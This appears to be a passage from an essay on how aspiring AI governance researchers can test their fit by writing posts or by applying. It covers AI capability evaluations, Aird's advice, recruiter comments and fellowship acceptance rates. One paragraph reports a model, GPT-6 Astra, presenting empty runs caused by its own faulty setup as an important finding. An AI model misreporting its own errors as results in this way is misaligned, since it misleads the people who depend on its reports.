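The study doesn't test Forum posts, and its numbers shouldn't be applied to them. The average proposal before ChatGPT took a minute and a half, while a post takes hours, and a research organisation can also interview people and set them tasks. But the same mechanism probably applies to posts. A tidy summary of a law like SB 53 used to show that the writer had read and understood it, but now it might show only that they had asked a model to summarise it.

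What an employer can still learn from a draft depends on what AI models do badly. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own work. In its October 2026 round, six models each attempted 11 tasks once, with about the same context as a new employee and no human help, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. They were weaker at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

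Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. One mistake illustrates what was missing. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, when a careful person would have wondered whether the setup was at fault.

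Newer models didn't close the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Other tests that autumn found similar weaknesses. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports on AI agents that wrote and reviewed research for 12 weeks. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code but had few new ideas.

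These results suggest that an employer should look for judgement in a draft: why the writer chose the question, which finding they put first, and whether they noticed that a surprising result might be their own mistake. In the SB 53 post, listing the four kinds of incident shows little judgement compared with recognising that the Hugging Face case depends on the fourth kind and saying which facts would settle it. Summaries and collections, the exercises Aird recommended that take the least effort, have probably lost the most value as evidence for employers, because they depend largely on skills that models now have. Hunting for errors may have lost some value too, at least where a program can do the checking.

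Epoch's tests don't cover Forum posts either, and they hold models to a professional standard. A model that falls short of that standard may still write a better post than most beginners, so a reader can't assume that a sensible interpretation came from the person whose name is on the post. Models also have fewer weaknesses than they used to. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their tests because one model could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

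An applicant can make a post more convincing by keeping their notes and early drafts, including the guess they wrote down before reading anything, and by being ready to discuss them. An employer would learn more from ten minutes of questions about why the applicant rejected a source, or what would change their conclusion, than from the Forum's label on AI-written text. Applicants need this evidence less when judging their own fit, because they know which parts they worked out themselves, so the test can still work as well for them as it did in 2021.

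## Whether to write or to apply first: Aird's 2022 advice and the response to it

By April 2022, Aird no longer put writing first. That month, in *Don't think, just apply! (usually)*, he and Akash advised people who wanted to test their fit to apply for a lot of jobs, grants, degrees and internships. They thought this was more useful than reading up on a field, taking short courses or doing independent projects. They suggested using whatever time was left after applying for those activities. Akash had edited and expanded a quick draft by Aird, and they warned that some of the reasoning might be wrong.

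### The argument for applying

The first form for a job or programme often takes only 30 to 120 minutes, and people can spend longer than that deciding whether to fill it in. Aird and Akash considered most of that time wasted, because it goes into deciding whether to accept an offer that most applicants never get. By their reasoning, someone unsure about moving to London for a three-month fellowship should send the form and consider the move if they reach a long work test or get an offer.

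Applying also produces evidence of fit. A work test gives applicants a taste of the job, and they find out whether they enjoyed it and how far they got. They may also gain career capital, meaning skills, knowledge, contacts and credentials that help in later jobs. An employer who turns someone down may, for example, recommend them for another role. Accepting an offer tests fit far better than any of this. A 12-week fellowship at 40 hours a week provides about 480 hours of supervised research, 32 times the 15 hours spent on the SB 53 post.

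Aird and Akash suggested about 20 applications a year for people looking for work and about five for everyone else, since one of the five might be worth a change of plan. They admitted that the numbers, which came mostly from Aird's own habits, felt "pretty made up". Aird's roughly 20 applications in 2019 had brought two offers, a success rate that few newcomers should expect. He and Akash were more confident in recommending that people set a rough bar, apply to whatever seems to clear it, and stop well short of 50 applications.

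They made an exception for time spent deciding what kind of work to look for, such as AI governance or animal welfare. A short piece of writing can help with that decision. Someone who can't get through 15 hours of work on a post about an AI law has a reason to look at other fields before sending 20 applications to AI governance organisations.

### Why independent research became the backup plan

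In the June 2022 list, Aird still thought independent research was sometimes worth trying. But he warned that doing it entirely alone often makes people less happy and productive and slows their learning. He expected most people to do better with a mentor, or at least regular feedback and an "accountability buddy", someone who checks on their progress. He concluded that it may often be best to apply for jobs or training programmes and treat independent research only as a backup plan.

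Aird offered no data for this, though it fits Hadshar's experience of getting unstuck when her mentor gave her a question. The warning matters most to someone planning to live on a grant and work alone for a year. Working alone for three weekends is unlikely to do much harm. A writer can also get some of the benefit of a mentor without joining a programme, and Aird suggested asking a potential mentor which topics they would like to supervise.

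He was still interested in writing as a skill. In a 2022 interview of nearly four hours for the podcast Hear This Idea, he tried to collect the advice that readers of his list would most often want. According to Rethink Priorities' *Senior Research Manager Michael Aird on Hear This Idea*, he discussed how to start looking for research roles, whether to stay in academia, and simple changes that improve research writing.

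### What 20 rejections show

Filling in the first forms for 20 applications takes between 10 and 40 hours. What someone can learn from the results depends on how likely each application was to succeed. If each application has an independent 1% chance of an offer, the probability of 20 rejections is about 82% (0.99^20), but if the chance is 5%, the probability is about 36% (0.95^20).

Suppose an applicant doesn't know which of these chances is theirs and initially thinks them equally likely. After 20 rejections, the probability that the true figure is 1% is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.36), or about 70%. The applicant has spent up to 40 hours, or more if some applications went past the first form, and their confidence in the 1% figure has risen only from 50% to 70%. Reaching 90% would take more than 50 straight rejections, and Aird and Akash thought that many applications was probably too many.

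Real applications aren't independent either. If someone sends the same badly written CV to every employer, it may cause all 20 rejections, which would then be better evidence about the CV than about the person's research.

An applicant learns more by counting the rounds they pass than by counting offers. If a well-suited person passes 20% of first rounds and a poorly suited one passes 10%, the chance of failing all 20 first rounds is about 1% for the well-suited person and about 12% for the other. An applicant who began with even odds and failed all 20 should then be about 91% sure of being poorly suited. These rates are invented, but people pass first rounds much more often than they get offers, so passing none is stronger evidence than getting no offers. Aird and Akash similarly argued, without arithmetic, that one rejection is the normal result and shows little, while many rejections for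 one type of role, or a strong result in a single work test, show a fair amount.

### The response from applicants and recruiters

A commenter with a decade of hiring experience agreed with most of the post. The commenter worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. People who reached the final stage of its hiring process often said they were surprised to get that far and had applied only because a friend told them to. The commenter also searched the records of past applicants when helping other organisations hire. One person whom Open Philanthropy had rejected got a think tank job this way, which soon led to an influential role in the White House.

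An applicant complained that EA organisations ask "insanely big questions" in their initial application forms, such as how to weigh the moral value of humans against that of animals. The more someone has thought about such a question, the more daunting it is to answer in 45 minutes. The applicant was probably going to skip some jobs at Aird's own organisation because they were unsure how best to spend $10 million on improving the long-term future. This is a problem for advice that depends on forms being quick to complete, because the people most put off may be those who take the questions seriously.

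Another commenter found withdrawing from a hiring process stressful because it felt like letting people down. Aird answered that hirers rarely mind, and that even a 75% chance of withdrawing only divides the value of an application by four. He and Akash had estimated that marking a two-hour work test takes about ten minutes, which means the applicant spends 12 times as long on it as the marker does. Employers' desire for more applications is therefore a poor reason for any one person to apply.

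The advice came up again in July 2025, in *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs*, a question-and-answer thread on the Forum. Someone asked when a job seeker should give up or change direction. Dee Kathuria, a recruiting consultant at Open Philanthropy, described broadly following Aird's advice during a mid-career search about two years earlier and burning out halfway through. Kathuria then volunteered at several organisations and chose roles more carefully. The search took five months, with more than 20 applications and about 100 hours of research, preparation, interviews and tests. Kathuria's rule had been to give up or change course after about 100 hours without progress.

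Aird replied that he had never simply said "just apply". His opening lines told people not to think for too long before applying, and limited that advice to applications with a short first form. He expected that some people had taken the idea too far, perhaps after reading only the title, but he thought the post had been a useful nudge on balance. Nobody has the figures to check whether it was useful on balance. Kathuria's case does support his view that some people took the idea too far, because more than 20 applications in five months is over twice the pace he recommended.

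The 30-to-120-minute estimate also leaves out much of the time an application can take. Kathuria spent a little under five hours on each one. In *Applying to EA orgs*, posted in October 2025, a recruiter at the charity incubator Ambitious Impact described applying to 16 EA organisations and spending over 100 hours on the search, or more than six hours per application. Someone planning 20 applications could therefore expect to spend about 100 hours, enough time to write six or seven posts like the one on SB 53.

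Calum Richards, a recruiter at the charity evaluator GiveWell, had spent hundreds of hours applying for about 80 jobs, and thought that more people apply too little than too much. Richards also described being rejected by one organisation for showing too little commitment to effective altruism in some short answers, despite nearly a decade in the movement. Richards learned the reason a year later, but most applicants never do. Phil Zealley, who led recruiting at Open Philanthropy, said lack of feedback was one of the two main complaints from its candidates. Lack of feedback is the weakest part of the case for applications as a test of fit, because a rejected applicant usually knows only which round they failed, while someone who reads a draft can point to the paragraph where the argument fails.

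### Getting into AI governance research in 2025 and 2026

How far Aird's ranking holds in AI governance depends on how many applicants get in. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 in 2024. GovAI took 81 people into its three-month fellowships that year (the director's introduction gives 74), which is less than one in 200. Places still grew slightly faster than applications, up from about 36 the year before, and GovAI planned to take around 100 fellows in 2026. About 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship, so an offer is valuable.

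According to IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025), the institute chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants. It expects to take up to 45 in spring 2027. MATS says its acceptance rate is about 4–7%. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data, reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026. A companion page, *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), reports 878 applicants three cohorts earlier.

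| Programme | Places and applications | Share accepted | Writing and tests in the selection process |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI fellowships | 81 fellows, 18,000 applications (2025) | about 0.5% | Written application, 20-minute reasoning test, paid work test |
| IAPS fellowship | 29 fellows, over 5,600 applicants (2025) | about 0.5% | Application, then a written task |
| MATS, all tracks | about 120 offers, about 2,200 applicants (summer 2026) | about 5% | General application, then tests that vary by track and mentor |

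Pivotal, another research fellowship, typically accepts about 3% of applicants, according to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*. If someone had the average chance at all four fellowships and the results were independent, applying once to each would lead to at least one offer about 9% of the time. Few people have exactly average chances, but the figure suggests that applying widely may not soon lead to the better test.

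None of the three programmes in the table lists a published post as a requirement. For its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, GovAI asks for clear and concise writing, has no strict degree requirement, and sets its own work test. IAPS considers research and writing skills a strong plus for its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* but doesn't require them, since some fellows do practical policy work. It looks mainly for good judgement and an understanding of what AI will mean for society.

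MATS gives independent writing the most weight. It counts blog posts and self-directed projects as evidence of ability, and advises applicants to publish their findings to build a track record and earn strong references. MATS's *Policy and Governance* page asks for people who can reason and write clearly, and one mentor there would ideally like applicants who have already written relevant papers. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* page bars applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form allows it.

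The unsigned analysis describes publication record as the most consistent signal across cohorts, although a journal article counts for more than a weekend post. For policy and governance applicants, *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* (2026) compares scores from each stage with whether any mentor put the applicant on a ranked list. Mentors ranked none of the 91 applicants whose research skills a language model had rated low based on their materials. The writing test was much less informative. A randomly chosen ranked applicant had a better test score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Only 82 people took the test, so the true figure could be a good deal higher or lower.

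In three earlier MATS cohorts, information from the application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated the fellows MATS had admitted. If MATS can't predict performance better than that with full application files, one rejection is weak evidence of how well an applicant would perform.

### What this means for someone choosing

Unlike posts, applications have deadlines, so a person who sees a suitable round open should apply first. As of December 2026, the latest rounds at GovAI, IAPS and MATS have closed. A newcomer who starts now has time to write something before the next ones, and can apply for jobs and grants in the meantime.

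Outside those gaps, 15 hours is enough for either one short post or ten first forms at 90 minutes each. If each form has a 1% chance of leading to an offer, ten forms bring at least one offer about 10% of the time. At 5% per form, that rises to about 40%. The post can't lead directly to 480 hours of supervised research, but it almost always teaches its author something. People who already have a good thesis or policy memo to show should therefore use the hours for forms. For someone with nothing to show, writing one post first is probably better, particularly before applying to MATS, where a low research rating seems to end a policy application.

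Writing and applying compete less in practice than Aird's ranking suggests. AI governance has few programmes for newcomers, and most open only once or twice a year, so applicants will often have time left to write after applying to everything available. They can also reapply after a rejection. In *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), mentors ranked 15.2% of people who had applied to MATS before, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. The gap doesn't prove that anyone improved, because those who came close the first time may be the most likely to try again. But the months between rounds are long enough to write a post, get two people to criticise it, and add it to the next application.
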